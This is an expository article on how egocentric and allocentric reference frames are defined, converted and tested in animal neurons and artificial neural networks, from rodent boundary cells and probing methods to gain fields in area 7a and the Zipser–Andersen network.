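# Egocentric and allocentric reference frames in the representations learned by neural networks

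## What egocentric and allocentric reference frames are

A reference frame consists of an origin and a set of axes, and a position has coordinates only relative to some frame. An egocentric frame has its origin at the agent, and its axes turn when the agent turns, as in "two metres to my left". An allocentric frame is fixed to the world, as in "two metres north of the door", which stays true wherever the speaker stands and whichever way she faces. The distinction comes from research on how people and animals navigate. Researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error. A network that steers a robot or plays a board game has to track a changing situation, and the frame it uses affects which parts of its learning still apply when the room or the camera changes.

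When an agent moves, an egocentric code must change for every object, while an allocentric code must change only in the agent's own entry. Hauser (2026), in *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, contrasts desert ants with fruit bats. A foraging *Cataglyphis* ant keeps a running distance and bearing to its nest. If an experimenter picks up a homeward-bound ant and sets it down elsewhere, it walks towards where the nest would have been if the ant had not been moved. No part of that code represents the ant, which is the implicit starting point of the vector. A map of the kind Hauser credits to bats has entries for the cave and the distant hills, and these stay correct as the bat flies about. To get home, the bat also needs an accurate entry for itself on the map.

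### Converting one description into the other

On a flat floor the conversion takes one line. Let p be the agent's position and x the object's position, both in world coordinates, and let θ be the heading, the direction the agent faces, here measured anticlockwise from east. The egocentric vector is

e = R(−θ)(x − p)

where R(−θ) turns a pair (a, b) into (a cos θ + b sin θ, −a sin θ + b cos θ). The subtraction moves the origin to the agent, and the rotation lines the axes up with its heading. The first number in e is then the distance ahead and the second the distance to the left, with a minus sign for the right. The formula also runs backwards: x = p + R(θ)e.

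An agent stands in a room at p = (2, 1), two metres east and one metre north of the south-west corner, and a chair stands at x = (5, 5). The difference x − p is (3, 4), so the chair is five metres away. While the agent faces east, θ is zero and the chair is three metres ahead and four to the left. The agent then turns 90° to its left, on the spot, and faces north. The formula now gives e = (4, −3), which puts the chair four metres ahead and three to the right. The chair's room coordinates are still (5, 5), but its egocentric bearing, the direction of the chair measured from the agent's heading, has changed from 53° left to 37° right, a change of 90° that matches the turn.

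Converting a direction between the two frames requires only the agent's heading, because the egocentric bearing equals the world direction minus the heading. *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery* represents the retrosplenial cortex as doing this conversion, using the current head direction to turn an egocentric code into an allocentric one. Converting an egocentric location to room coordinates also requires the agent's position.

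An agent can also update its egocentric vector e without knowing p or θ. If it moves by d, measured along its own axes, and then turns by Δθ, the new vector is R(−Δθ)(e − d). This is path integration, the method the ant uses. It also explains the ant's mistake, because an ant carried by an experimenter takes no steps, so its vector doesn't change.

### Place, heading and role

A description can depend on the agent's location, heading or role. In chess, for example, the player has no location or heading on the board, but a description of the position can still depend on which side they are playing. A player-relative encoding marks each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so every label flips when the turn passes, even for pieces that haven't moved. Hauser argues that the egocentric–allocentric distinction applies to temporal, bodily and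 cognitive properties as well as spatial ones, and role is a natural further case.

An agent's place and heading are separate, so a code can be relative to its place but not its heading, or the reverse. The table shows the chair's position as the agent makes the turn described above and then walks four metres north.

| Description of the chair | Facing east | After the turn to north | After the walk |
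|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and axes fixed to the room | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Origin at the agent, axes aligned with the compass | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Origin and axes fixed to the agent's starting pose | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Egocentric | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | (0, −3) |

Three of the four rows agree at the start, so no single snapshot could tell those codes apart.

The in-between rows describe real codes. Boundary vector cells are neurons that fire when a wall lies at a set distance from the animal in a set world direction, so they belong to the row with its origin at the agent and its axes aligned with the compass. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, calls their signal allocentric because it does not depend on which way the animal faces. Hauser uses "hybrid" for a stage in a classic model of rodent navigation that has egocentric distances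 and allocentric bearings. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, reserves "allocentric" for the location of one external object relative to another, independent of the observer's position and orientation. A wall's distance from the animal does not meet that definition. This disagreement is about terminology, and stating the origin and the axes separately resolves it.

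Filimon also argues, more substantively, that all spatial representation may depend on egocentric frames. A window "left of the door" is right of it for someone who has stepped inside the house, so the phrase only sounds allocentric. Even compass directions may depend on the body, since people who can point towards Moscow on an ordinary map of Germany find it harder when the map is upside down. The map example is weaker because it suggests that people prefer to work with north at the top, and they could still also hold a code that does not depend on their viewpoint.

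Artificial systems often use codes anchored to a starting pose. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, placed agents at random points in simulated houses and used each starting pose to define the coordinates for the whole episode. They call this system agent-centric, but it doesn't move with the agent, so it works like a world frame for that episode. *VGGT* (2025) describes a network that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions from images and expresses its predictions in the first camera's frame. This was still the usual default in May 2026, when Nagoor Kani and Snavely (2026), in *G3T Up! Gravity Aligned Coordinate Frames Simplify Pointmap Processing*, proposed a compromise that keeps the origin at the camera but aligns the vertical axis with gravity. The rotation between two gravity-aligned frames is always about the vertical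 axis, whereas two camera frames can also differ in pitch and roll.

### Input, internal code and action

A network has a reference frame at each of three stages (input, memory and output), and these frames can differ. In *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish between sensory information, spatial knowledge and movement instructions in animals, and they allow the instructions to be egocentric ("take the corridor to the left") or allocentric. The agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained received the goal and their own position and heading in coordinates anchored to the starting point, but their actions were egocentric. They could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10° left or right, or stop. The network had to take heading into account somewhere between input and output, but where it did so, and which frame its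 memory used, cannot be determined from the inputs and outputs alone.

Robot arms have a similar mismatch. The usual controller is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *One View, One Action* (November 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which images arrive in the frames of several cameras, while the arm's state and actions are in the robot's control frame. A camera image has a screen-fixed frame, which matches the world frame only if the camera never moves or turns. The network must therefore learn the conversion from camera frame to robot frame without being given it, and a conversion learned for one camera position is wrong for another. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, report that the model π0, trained from one viewpoint, succeeded in about 65.3% of simulated trials from that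 viewpoint and in 6.3% after the camera rotated by 15°.

One remedy is to make the frames agree. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, trained models to output movements in the camera's frame, then converted these to the robot's frame using the camera's measured position. Li and colleagues instead had the network estimate the camera's pose from the image. π0's average success rate across unfamiliar simulated viewpoints rose from 33.2% to 51.4%. On a real arm with the camera turned by 15°, it rose from 16.0% to 29.3%, still far below the 79.0% that the modified model reached with the camera in its usual place. Either the mismatch of frames causes only part of the failure, or this method only partly corrects the mismatch.

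Designers can also choose the reference frame of a network's inputs. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari video games from lists of objects and their positions, given either in screen coordinates or relative to the player's character. On a scale where 1 is roughly human performance, switching to relative positions raised the aggregate score from 0.54 to 1.10 for one type of network and from 0.62 to 0.77 for a simpler one. On altered versions of the games, the stronger agent lost 4% of its score with relative inputs and 30% with absolute ones. Atari characters have no meaningful heading, so the conversion required only the subtraction x − p. In another game, Tag, the objects had headings, so the conversion also required the rotation. The agent with relative inputs made 22.4 catches in 500 steps of Tag, while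 the agent with absolute inputs made 1.8.

Relative input discards the agent's own position and heading, so the agent can locate itself in the world only if the scene contains fixed objects that serve as landmarks. If the game expects actions in world directions, the output must be converted back using the rotation R(θ).

### Networks, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network is a large collection of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit adds up its inputs, using weights learned in training, and passes on a number called its activation. "Deep learning" refers to using many layers of units to extract progressively higher-level features from the input.

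Later sections discuss several kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so its early activations keep the image's layout. A sequence model processes a series of items, such as words in a text or moves in a game, and often learns by predicting the next one. Recurrent sequence models carry a memory from step to step, while transformers draw on earlier items directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The mapping it learns from observations to actions is called its policy. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* (Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber, 2020) traces this method to conditioning experiments in psychology. These categories overlap; for example, the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues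 were recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations, without changing the network. Wijmans and colleagues used one to test whether their agents' memory encoded collisions with walls. The agents could sense only their own motion, yet the probe identified collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy. Researchers can go further with an intervention, in which they change some activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

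### What "encodes" has to mean

A probe can recover the chair's room coordinates from an agent's activations even if the agent has no map of the room. If the activations encode the chair's egocentric vector and the agent's position and heading, the room coordinates follow from the formula, and a powerful enough probe will learn the formula. Probing would then succeed for both frames, whichever one the network uses.

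"Encodes" therefore has to mean more than "contains the information". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four properties that discussions of representation often confuse. An internal state may carry information; the information may be useful for the system's goals; it may be in a format the system can use; and the system may actually use it. For example, signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a simple readout could extract that information only after much further processing.

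A simple probe is useful because it tests the format in which a network holds information. Most probes are linear and can only form weighted sums of activations. Subtraction is a weighted sum, so if separate units hold x and p, a linear probe can read off x − p whether or not the network computes it. A rotation R(θ)e, however, contains products such as cos θ times the distance ahead, and no weighted sum of separate signals for heading and egocentric position reproduces those products over the full range of headings. If a linear probe reads world-aligned positions accurately at every heading, that is evidence that the network has already done the rotation or never needed to, but much weaker evidence about which origin the network uses. Restricting the probe to weighted sums also relies on an assumption about what later stages can compute, and Baker and colleagues note that even single neurons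 can perform nonlinear operations.

Neuroscientists apply a comparable standard to single cells. Filimon, following Deneve and Pouget, counts a neuron as explicitly coding "left of the object" only if its response stays the same wherever the object is relative to the observer.

Even a well-formatted signal may go unused. Baker and colleagues stress that decoding a signal cannot establish that it is used, which requires causal evidence. Their example from the brain is area MT, which is thought to represent the direction of motion partly because intervening there changed monkeys' decisions about moving dots. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes criteria for artificial networks based on the same idea. Activations represent a property if they correlate with it, if removing the information harms performance, and if inserting it where it does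 not belong makes the network err in the predicted way.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to a related set of criteria, which Harding proposed in 2023. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general, and that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and doesn't belong in the definition. These objections have some force if the criteria define representation, but much less if they only serve as a test. For example, writing "three metres ahead" into an egocentric code should send an agent forward whatever its heading, whereas writing a room coordinate into an allocentric code should send it to one spot, with turns that depend on its initial heading.

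## How to test which frame a neuron or unit uses

Most of what neuroscientists know about reference frames comes from recording single neurons while a rat or mouse forages for scattered food in a box. Neurons fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. To draw a tuning map, researchers split the floor into small squares and divide the number of spikes in each square by the time the animal spent there. The standard map averages over all the directions the animal faced, which can hide the frame the neuron uses.

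### Tuning maps split by heading

Suppose a rat explores a square arena. One of its neurons fires when a wall is just west of the rat, and another fires when a wall is just to the rat's left.

| The rat faces | "Wall to the west" fires along | "Wall on my left" fires along |
|---|---|---|
| North | the west wall | the west wall |
| East | the west wall | the north wall |
| South | the west wall | the east wall |
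| West | the west wall | the south wall |
| All headings averaged | the west wall | all four walls |

The two maps are identical when the rat faces north and differ at the other three headings. Averaging over the four headings turns the map of the "wall on my left" neuron into a ring around the arena, the same ring produced by a neuron that fires near any wall, whichever way the rat faces.

van Wijngaarden, Babl and Ito (2020), in *Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding*, found many such rings in the retrosplenial cortex of rats. From 5,415 neurons they picked out 485 whose averaged maps resembled a ring. Once they took the rat's heading into account, 190 of the 485 turned out to fire mainly when the nearest wall lay at a particular egocentric bearing. The other 295 had no reliable bearing, so on this evidence they signal only that a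 wall is near.

Researchers can also map a neuron's firing relative to the animal. Hinman, Chapman and Hasselmo (2019) did this in *Neuronal representation of environmental boundaries in egocentric coordinates* for the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. For each spike, they plotted where the walls lay relative to the rat's direction of travel, then corrected for how often the walls lay there during the session. On such a map, the "wall on my left" neuron has a single patch of firing, on the left. The mean resultant length measures how concentrated the firing is, from 0 if it is even across all bearings to 1 if every spike comes at the same bearing.

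A rat can look one way while moving another, so "heading" needs to be defined as either head direction or movement direction. Hinman and colleagues found that their striatal neurons followed movement direction more closely. *Egocentric boundary vector tuning of the retrosplenial cortex* (Alexander, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) found that retrosplenial neurons followed head direction more closely, with a typical mean resultant length of 0.22 for head direction and 0.14 for movement direction. The definition affects which neurons count as egocentric. In the retrosplenial study, 15 neurons qualified only by head direction and 28 only by movement direction.

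Adding a wall can separate "wall to the west" from "at the western edge of this room", which splitting a map by heading cannot do because neither depends on heading. In *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014) put a barrier in the middle of the arena, at right angles to the direction in which each neuron seemed to detect walls. If a neuron fired along the south wall, for example, the barrier ran from west to east. A neuron for "wall to the south" should then also fire along the barrier's north side, whereas a neuron for one place in the room should not. By their criterion, 42 of 57 neurons also fired along the predicted side of the barrier, which makes them boundary vector cells.

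### The sampling confound

Heading-split maps work only if the animal visits each place at each heading. But an animal close to a wall usually faces along it, so its position, its heading and the wall's bearing are correlated.

Uneven sampling can make neurons that use different reference frames look the same. Suppose a rat only runs clockwise around the edge of the arena. It runs north along the west wall and east along the north wall, always with the wall on its left. A neuron that fires near any wall then looks the same as one that fires only when a wall is on the rat's left. A compass neuron that fires whenever the rat faces north looks like a neuron for the west wall. Dividing by the time spent in each place doesn't help, because the rat never faced any other direction there. Real rats are less regular, but Stewart and colleagues note that uneven sampling is unavoidable in freely moving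 animals and often worst at the boundaries.

They applied a correction for it to their 46 boundary vector cells. They divided position and direction into about 60 bins each, because their measure, information per second, depends heavily on the number of bins. After correction, the cells' firing carried 0.40 bits per second about the rat's location and 0.16 about its direction. This supported the original classification, that these cells signal where the walls are and depend little on which way the rat faces.

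Measurements of directional tuning in place fields need a similar correction. *Directional Tuning of Phase Precession Properties in the Hippocampus* models a neuron's firing as the product of a position term and a direction term, and fits both together so that a heading that is common in one corner isn't mistaken for one the neuron responds to. This model assumes that the neuron has the same directional preference everywhere, so it can't reproduce the firing of a "wall on my left" neuron, which responds to different headings at different walls.

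Researchers can easily avoid confounding position with heading in simulations, because they can put the agent at every position and heading in turn. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) did this with six headings in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*.

### Shuffled controls and model comparison

Even a neuron that fires at random will seem to have some tuning. The usual control is to shift all the neuron's spikes in time relative to the animal's track, and to repeat this with many different shifts. Each shift preserves the pattern of spikes and the animal's movements but breaks the link between them. Researchers then accept a neuron as tuned if its real tuning score is higher than, say, 99% of the shifted scores. About one untuned neuron in a hundred passes this test by chance, which would be about nine of the 939 neurons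 that Hinman and colleagues recorded. They counted 171 egocentric boundary cells, which also had to be stable across the two halves of the session.

A shuffle test can rule out chance but not a confound, because shuffling breaks the neuron's relation to every variable at once. If a rat only runs clockwise around its enclosure, its heading is correlated with its position, so a compass neuron would pass a shuffle test for position. Some retrosplenial neurons also respond to heading with a fourfold symmetry. *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices* adds a minimum tuning strength to the shuffle test so that these are not classified as compass neurons.

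To deal with correlated predictors, researchers fit a model that contains all of them, then remove one group of predictors at a time and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. If a neuron follows heading rather than position, removing position barely worsens the predictions as long as heading stays in the model.

Alexander and colleagues used this method to check a specific worry. They had classified 134 of 555 retrosplenial neurons as egocentric boundary cells, but a rat with a wall on its left is more likely to turn right, so a neuron that fires during right turns could look like a "wall on my left" neuron. They first mapped firing against the rat's own movements and found stable tuning in only 28 of the 134. They then fitted each neuron with three groups of predictors:

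- allocentric: position in the arena and head direction
- self-motion: speed and turning
- egocentric: distance and bearing of the arena's centre, which stood in for the walls because it is a single point

They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters, and the classification still held under this control. For a typical egocentric boundary cell, removing the egocentric predictors worsened the score by 187 points more than removing the allocentric ones, and by 239 points more than removing self-motion. For the other 421 neurons, the corresponding differences were −15 and about zero.

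Model comparison can also leave a neuron unclassified. *Structure, Dynamics, and Neural Codes in a Bat Social Network* (2026) compares models in which hippocampal neurons encode the absolute or the relative locations of other bats, and classifies a neuron only if one model beats the other by a set margin. Of 394 neurons, 73 were classified as egocentric and 99 as allocentric, so more than half had no clear frame by this standard.

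### Moving the arena and its landmarks

An experimenter can break the correlation between predictors by changing the surroundings, instead of relying on a statistical model to separate them afterwards. In a single square arena, for example, the centre has a fixed position relative to the walls, so the model that Alexander and colleagues fitted could not separate the effect of the centre from that of the walls. Hinman and colleagues separated them by recording 12 egocentric boundary cells in arenas whose walls differed in length by 50 centimetres, which puts the centre 25 centimetres further from each wall in the larger arena. The median distance from the wall at which the neurons fired went from 16 to 19 centimetres, a statistically insignificant change, so their firing depended on the walls rather than the centre.

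Rotating the environment tests whether a neuron's axes are fixed to the animal or to the world. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so Alexander and colleagues turned their arena by 45°, the angle that puts its walls furthest out of line with the room. The 29 egocentric boundary cells still fired when a wall was at nearly the same bearing and distance from the rat, with median changes of 9° and 3 centimetres. The rat's whole sense of direction might have turned with the arena, and then a neuron tuned to a wall in one world direction would also have kept responding to the same wall. But four compass neurons recorded at the same time stayed aligned with the room, which ruled this out.

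van Wijngaarden and colleagues turned the arena and its landmark lights together by 90°. The compass neurons shifted by a median of 63°, while 31 neurons tuned to the bearing of a wall did not shift at all. This fits an egocentric code but leaves open how the brain produces it. If the wall's world direction and the rat's heading turn together, the egocentric bearing stays the same. The brain could be computing the bearing from a map or sensing it directly.

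Moving one landmark while the rest of the room stays fixed shows whether a neuron's tuning is anchored to that landmark or to the room. LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, trained rats to visit an unmarked spot in an arena with a large white card on the south wall, then moved the card to an adjacent wall. In the postrhinal cortex, which receives heavy visual input, the preferred directions of direction-tuned neurons rotated with the card, by 51° when it moved one way and 63° when it moved the other. When the researchers added a second card on the opposite wall, many of these neurons fired at two opposite headings. Neurons in and next to the medial entorhinal cortex stayed aligned with the room in both cases.

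A neuron whose firing follows a cue card may still be allocentric. It may respond to the direction the rat faces relative to the card, which is a direction in a world frame that moves with the card. Cue rotation distinguishes one world anchor from another, but researchers also need the heading-split maps to distinguish a world-anchored code from one relative to the body.

### The cross maze and other tests of behaviour

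Behaviour can show which frame an animal's choices depend on, without neural recordings. The classic apparatus is a cross-shaped maze. An animal starts in the south arm and learns to find food in the east arm, which it can do either by learning to turn right or by learning the food's location. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm to see which it learned. An animal that learned the turn goes right again and ends up in the west arm, while one that learned the location turns left and goes to the east arm.

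An animal that goes to the east arm may have learned a direction ("head east") instead of a place. Researchers can tell which it learned by sliding the whole maze east, so that the west arm ends where the east arm used to.

Experimenters can also train animals on tasks where only one rule works. In *Flexible use of allocentric and egocentric spatial memories activates differential neural networks* (2020), Rinaldi, De Leonibus and colleagues did this with mice in a modified cross maze. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026), Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues used an open arena with six sand-filled wells, one of which held food each day. Rats started from several sides of the arena in the allocentric version and from the same side throughout a session in the egocentric version.

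Three further tests confirmed that the rats had learned what the experimenters intended. When curtains hid the landmarks outside the arena, the allocentric group chose almost at random, while the egocentric group did as well as before. The egocentric group also coped when the experimenters rotated the start and the food well together by 180°. Rats in the allocentric group could find the right well from a start box they had not used that day.

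None of this identifies the frame of a particular neuron. Gobbo and colleagues found place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, in both groups, with more in the allocentric group. In the experiment by LaChance and colleagues, the rats mostly kept going to the correct spot after the card had moved, even though the tuning of their postrhinal neurons rotated with the card. Ekstrom, Arnold and Iaria (2014) argue in *A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings* that almost all the tasks in past studies of people involve both frames. Testing from a new starting point reduces this problem only if the egocentric and allocentric rules predict different choices from there.

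### Readouts fitted at some headings or turns and tested on others

When researchers fit a probe to many of a network's units at once, the confound takes a different form. In a board game between Black and White, let c be +1 if the piece on an occupied square is black and −1 if it is white, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The player-relative label m = s × c is then +1 for a piece of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece.

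Suppose a network has a unit whose activation equals m, and no unit for colour. A researcher sorts the positions by turn and fits a separate probe for colour to each set. The probe for Black's turns needs a weight of +1, because c = m there, and the probe for White's turns needs −1, because c = −m. Both score 100%, even though no unit represents colour. The same happens if the unit's activation equals c and the probes predict m. Separate probes therefore cannot distinguish the two frames, because sorting the positions by turn supplies s, and s converts one label into the other.

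The remedy is to fit the probe on Black's turns and test it on White's. If the unit holds m, the colour probe gets every piece wrong and the player-relative probe gets every piece right. If the unit holds c, the results are the other way round. Activations may also differ between the two players' turns for unrelated reasons and make any probe less accurate, so a drop in the colour probe's accuracy is only weak evidence that the unit holds m. The evidence is strong if the colour probe systematically reverses the colours while the player-relative probe remains accurate.

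This test can fail if a network encodes both c and m. The two are equal on Black's turns, so a probe fitted there may put half its weight on each, and the two halves cancel on White's turns. Fitting one linear probe to positions from both turns avoids this problem, and the probe can then find c or m if the network encodes it directly. If the network encodes only m and s, a linear probe for colour can classify at most three of their four combinations correctly, because colour is the product of m and s, not a weighted sum of them. Studies of chess networks have to make the same choice of probe.

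The same problem arises with headings. In the earlier example of the chair, the egocentric vector and the world-aligned offset are both (3, 4) while the agent faces east, so a probe for the offset can copy the vector. After the agent turns north, the vector is (4, −3), and the same probe places the chair four metres east and three metres south of the agent. The predicted direction is wrong by 90°, the angle of the turn. Fitting and testing the probe at a single heading would not reveal this error.

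*Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* uses brain imaging to compare activity patterns for objects in different egocentric and allocentric directions. It also tests whether the same allocentric direction produces similar patterns in different rooms with the same layout. The parietal and retrosplenial cortex represented the target object's egocentric direction but not its allocentric direction.

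### Interventions

The tests so far show which frame fits a signal, and an intervention can show whether behaviour depends on that signal. Gobbo and colleagues used light to silence CA1, a part of the hippocampus, while rats waited in the start box. Rats trained on the allocentric task then made more mistakes, but those trained on the egocentric task did not. The same light had no effect on control rats whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein. CA1 activity therefore contributes to allocentric choices. The experiment doesn't show that each silenced neuron has an allocentric code, because silencing a region removes every signal in it.

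A neuron's frame also doesn't have to match that of its inputs. When van Wijngaarden and colleagues silenced input from the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains many allocentric neurons, the wall-related firing of retrosplenial neurons became less precise. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex had no significant effect on wall-related firing in the entorhinal cortex.

Artificial networks allow finer interventions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng injected noise into one unit at a time, but this too only shows which units their agents needed, not which frame those units use. To test the frame, a researcher can make the same change to the activations once for each of two headings. A change that makes a north-facing agent head west should also send an east-facing agent west if the code is allocentric, but north if it is egocentric.

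### Whether the frame is a matter of degree

One objection to all of these tests is that most neurons don't fall neatly into one class. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, recorded 794 neurons in 14 mice and classified them in two ways. Only 7% of the neurons encoded more than one variable according to standard tuning scores, which test for maps of an expected shape. The figure rose to 37% with models of position, head direction and speed that kept a variable only if it improved predictions on held-out data. Of the 28 neurons that were border cells by tuning score and encoded position in the models, 24 encoded more than one variable. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest treating the egocentric–allocentric distinction as gradual for similar reasons.

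A neuron can mix variables without having an intermediate frame. For example, a neuron that fires more when a wall is to the west, and also more when the animal runs fast, mixes two variables, but its wall signal is allocentric. The models that Hardcastle and colleagues fitted did not include egocentric bearing, so they would probably have classified a "wall on my left" neuron as a position neuron. Their percentages measure how many variables neurons combine, but are little evidence of how often the two frames mix.

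A neuron that fires only when the rat faces north with a wall on its left can equally be described as firing only when the rat faces north with a wall to the west, so testing that neuron alone cannot show which frame it uses. Most neurons that combine tuning to head direction with tuning to another variable are less selective than this, but the combination can still change which frame they appear to use. LaChance and colleagues searched for the point in the arena whose bearing best explained each postrhinal neuron's firing. For 91 neurons tuned to bearing alone, the best points clustered around the centre of the arena, while for 128 neurons that were also tuned to head direction, they were scattered across it.

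The sizes of the effects are therefore more informative than the labels. All 134 egocentric boundary cells in the study by Alexander and colleagues were mixed, in that they depended significantly on more than one group of predictors. But one of the example neurons was still mostly egocentric. Removing the egocentric predictors worsened the model's score by 399 points, compared with 106 for the allocentric predictors and 24 for self-motion.

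A group of neurons can also have a clearer frame than any of its members. Hardcastle and colleagues estimated the animal's position and head direction from a group of mixed neurons and from an equally large group of single-variable neurons. The average errors were 2.4 centimetres and 15° for the mixed group, compared with 4.5 centimetres and 30° for the single-variable group. Since mixed neurons can support accurate estimates, researchers can test whether a group's estimate stays accurate across headings even when they can't assign a frame to each neuron.

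## Gain fields and the conversion between frames

Converting a direction between frames only requires adding or subtracting an angle. But each neuron responds to a range of directions rather than storing an angle as a number, so the sum has to come from the combined activity of many neurons, some driven by what the animal sees and others by where its eyes or head are pointing.

Researchers first studied the conversion between frames in detail for eye movements. Let r be an object's angle from the direction of gaze, e the angle of the eyes in the head, and h the object's angle from straight ahead of the nose, with all angles positive to the right. Then h = r + e. If the eyes point 20° left and a lamp appears 30° to the right of gaze, the lamp is 10° right of the nose. When the eyes turn to the lamp, r falls to zero and e rises to 10°, so h is still 10°. This head-centred frame is egocentric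 because it turns with the head. The same mechanism can produce world directions if it uses heading instead of eye position.

### Eye position and visual responses in area 7a

People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, often have normal visual fields but cannot reach accurately for what they see. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a, a part of this region, in monkeys with their heads held still. The experimenters first mapped each neuron's receptive field, the part of the retina where a flashed spot excites it, while the monkey looked straight ahead. Then they had the monkey look at nine points, 20° apart, and moved the spot with its gaze so that the image always fell on the same part of the retina.

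A neuron with a purely retinal code would respond equally at all nine points. One typical neuron instead fired strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The visual background did not explain such differences, because they also appeared in darkness and, in 11 of 12 neurons, persisted when prisms made the monkey turn its eyes without changing the image of the room.

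The receptive field might have been fixed to the head, and so have slid across the retina as the eyes moved. To check, the experimenters flashed spots along a whole line through the field at different eye positions. The peak stayed at the same place on the retina and only its height changed. The response is therefore roughly a product,

response = f(r) × g(e)

where f is the receptive field and g is a gain that depends on eye position. Neuroscientists call this pattern a gain field. The experimenters measured responses at all nine points for 87 neurons, and eye position affected the visual response in 71. A tilted plane described the gain well in 39% of these and imperfectly in another 38%, while the rest had no planar component and usually peaked at some particular gaze. The evidence for multiplication itself is thinner, because the experimenters mapped the receptive field at several eye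 positions in only seven neurons.

Two hypothetical neurons show how a group of neurons with gain fields can locate an object relative to the head. Both have a bell-shaped receptive field centered 10° right of gaze, with a standard deviation of 18°, and both fire at up to 50 spikes per second. As the eyes move from 20° left to 20° right, neuron A's gain rises from 0.2 to 1 and neuron B's falls from 1 to 0.2.

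| Spot from gaze (r) | Eyes in head (e) | Spot from nose (h) | Neuron A, spikes/s | Neuron B, spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° right | 20° left | 10° left | 10 | 50 |
| 10° right | straight ahead | 10° right | 30 | 30 |
| 10° right | 20° right | 30° right | 50 | 10 |
| 42° right | 20° right | 62° right | 10 | 2 |

Neuron A's rate alone does not distinguish the first row from the last. Because A and B have the same receptive field, the ratio of their rates depends only on eye position. It is 1 to 5 in the first row and 5 to 1 in the last. Once the eye position e is known, the rates give f(r), and neurons with other receptive fields show which side of the peak the spot is on.

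Andersen and Zipser had found no neuron that responded to one head-centred location at every eye position. They concluded that head-centred location is represented only across the group of neurons. Other researchers later reported a few neurons with head-centred receptive fields elsewhere in the parietal cortex.

### The Zipser–Andersen network

In 1988 Zipser and Andersen trained an artificial network to do the same conversion. Of its 104 input units, 100 formed a 10 × 10 retinal grid, with receptive fields centred 8° apart. The other four signalled eye position, two for horizontal and two for vertical, and in each pair one unit's activity rose as the other's fell. Both kinds of input imitated neurons that the experimenters had recorded in area 7a.

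All the inputs fed a hidden layer, a layer between input and output that learns its responses during training. The simulations that Andersen and Zipser illustrate had nine hidden units, which fed two or four output units. The activity of each output unit had to rise or fall steadily with the spot's horizontal or vertical position relative to the head. Each hidden and output unit passed its summed input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flattens as its output nears 0 or 1.

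Training began with random weights. For each combination of retinal and eye position, the researchers compared the output with the correct head-centred position. Backpropagation then calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error and adjusted the weights to reduce it. After about 1,000 presentations the error was smaller than the 8° spacing of the retinal units, and with further training it fell almost to zero.

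The researchers specified only the inputs and outputs, yet the hidden units came to resemble neurons in area 7a. Their receptive fields stayed in place on the retina, while eye position scaled their responses in a roughly planar way. As in the monkeys, the fields were large and often oddly shaped, with more than one peak. In his account of the work, Zipser calls this unexpected and says the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

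These units only add their inputs, but the sigmoid makes the eye signal appear to multiply the visual response. Suppose a unit's total input is −4 without a spot and −2 with one. The spot raises its output from 0.02 to 0.12, a visual response of 0.10. If a change in eye position adds 2 to the total input, the same spot raises the output from 0.12 to 0.50, a response of 0.38. The eye signal has almost quadrupled the visual response and also raised the unit's background activity. On the straight middle part of the sigmoid, the eye signal would leave the visual response unchanged, and near the top, it would reduce the response.

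The researchers used background activity to compare the network with real neurons in more detail. Among neurons whose overall activity had a planar gain field, the background and the visual response changed together in 28%, only the visual response changed in 48%, and the two changed in different ways in 24%. The network mostly produced the first pattern when training could adjust the hidden units' thresholds. It often produced the second when the researchers fixed the thresholds, and the third when they gave the output units bell-shaped head-centred fields. They therefore needed several versions of the network to match the whole population of neurons.

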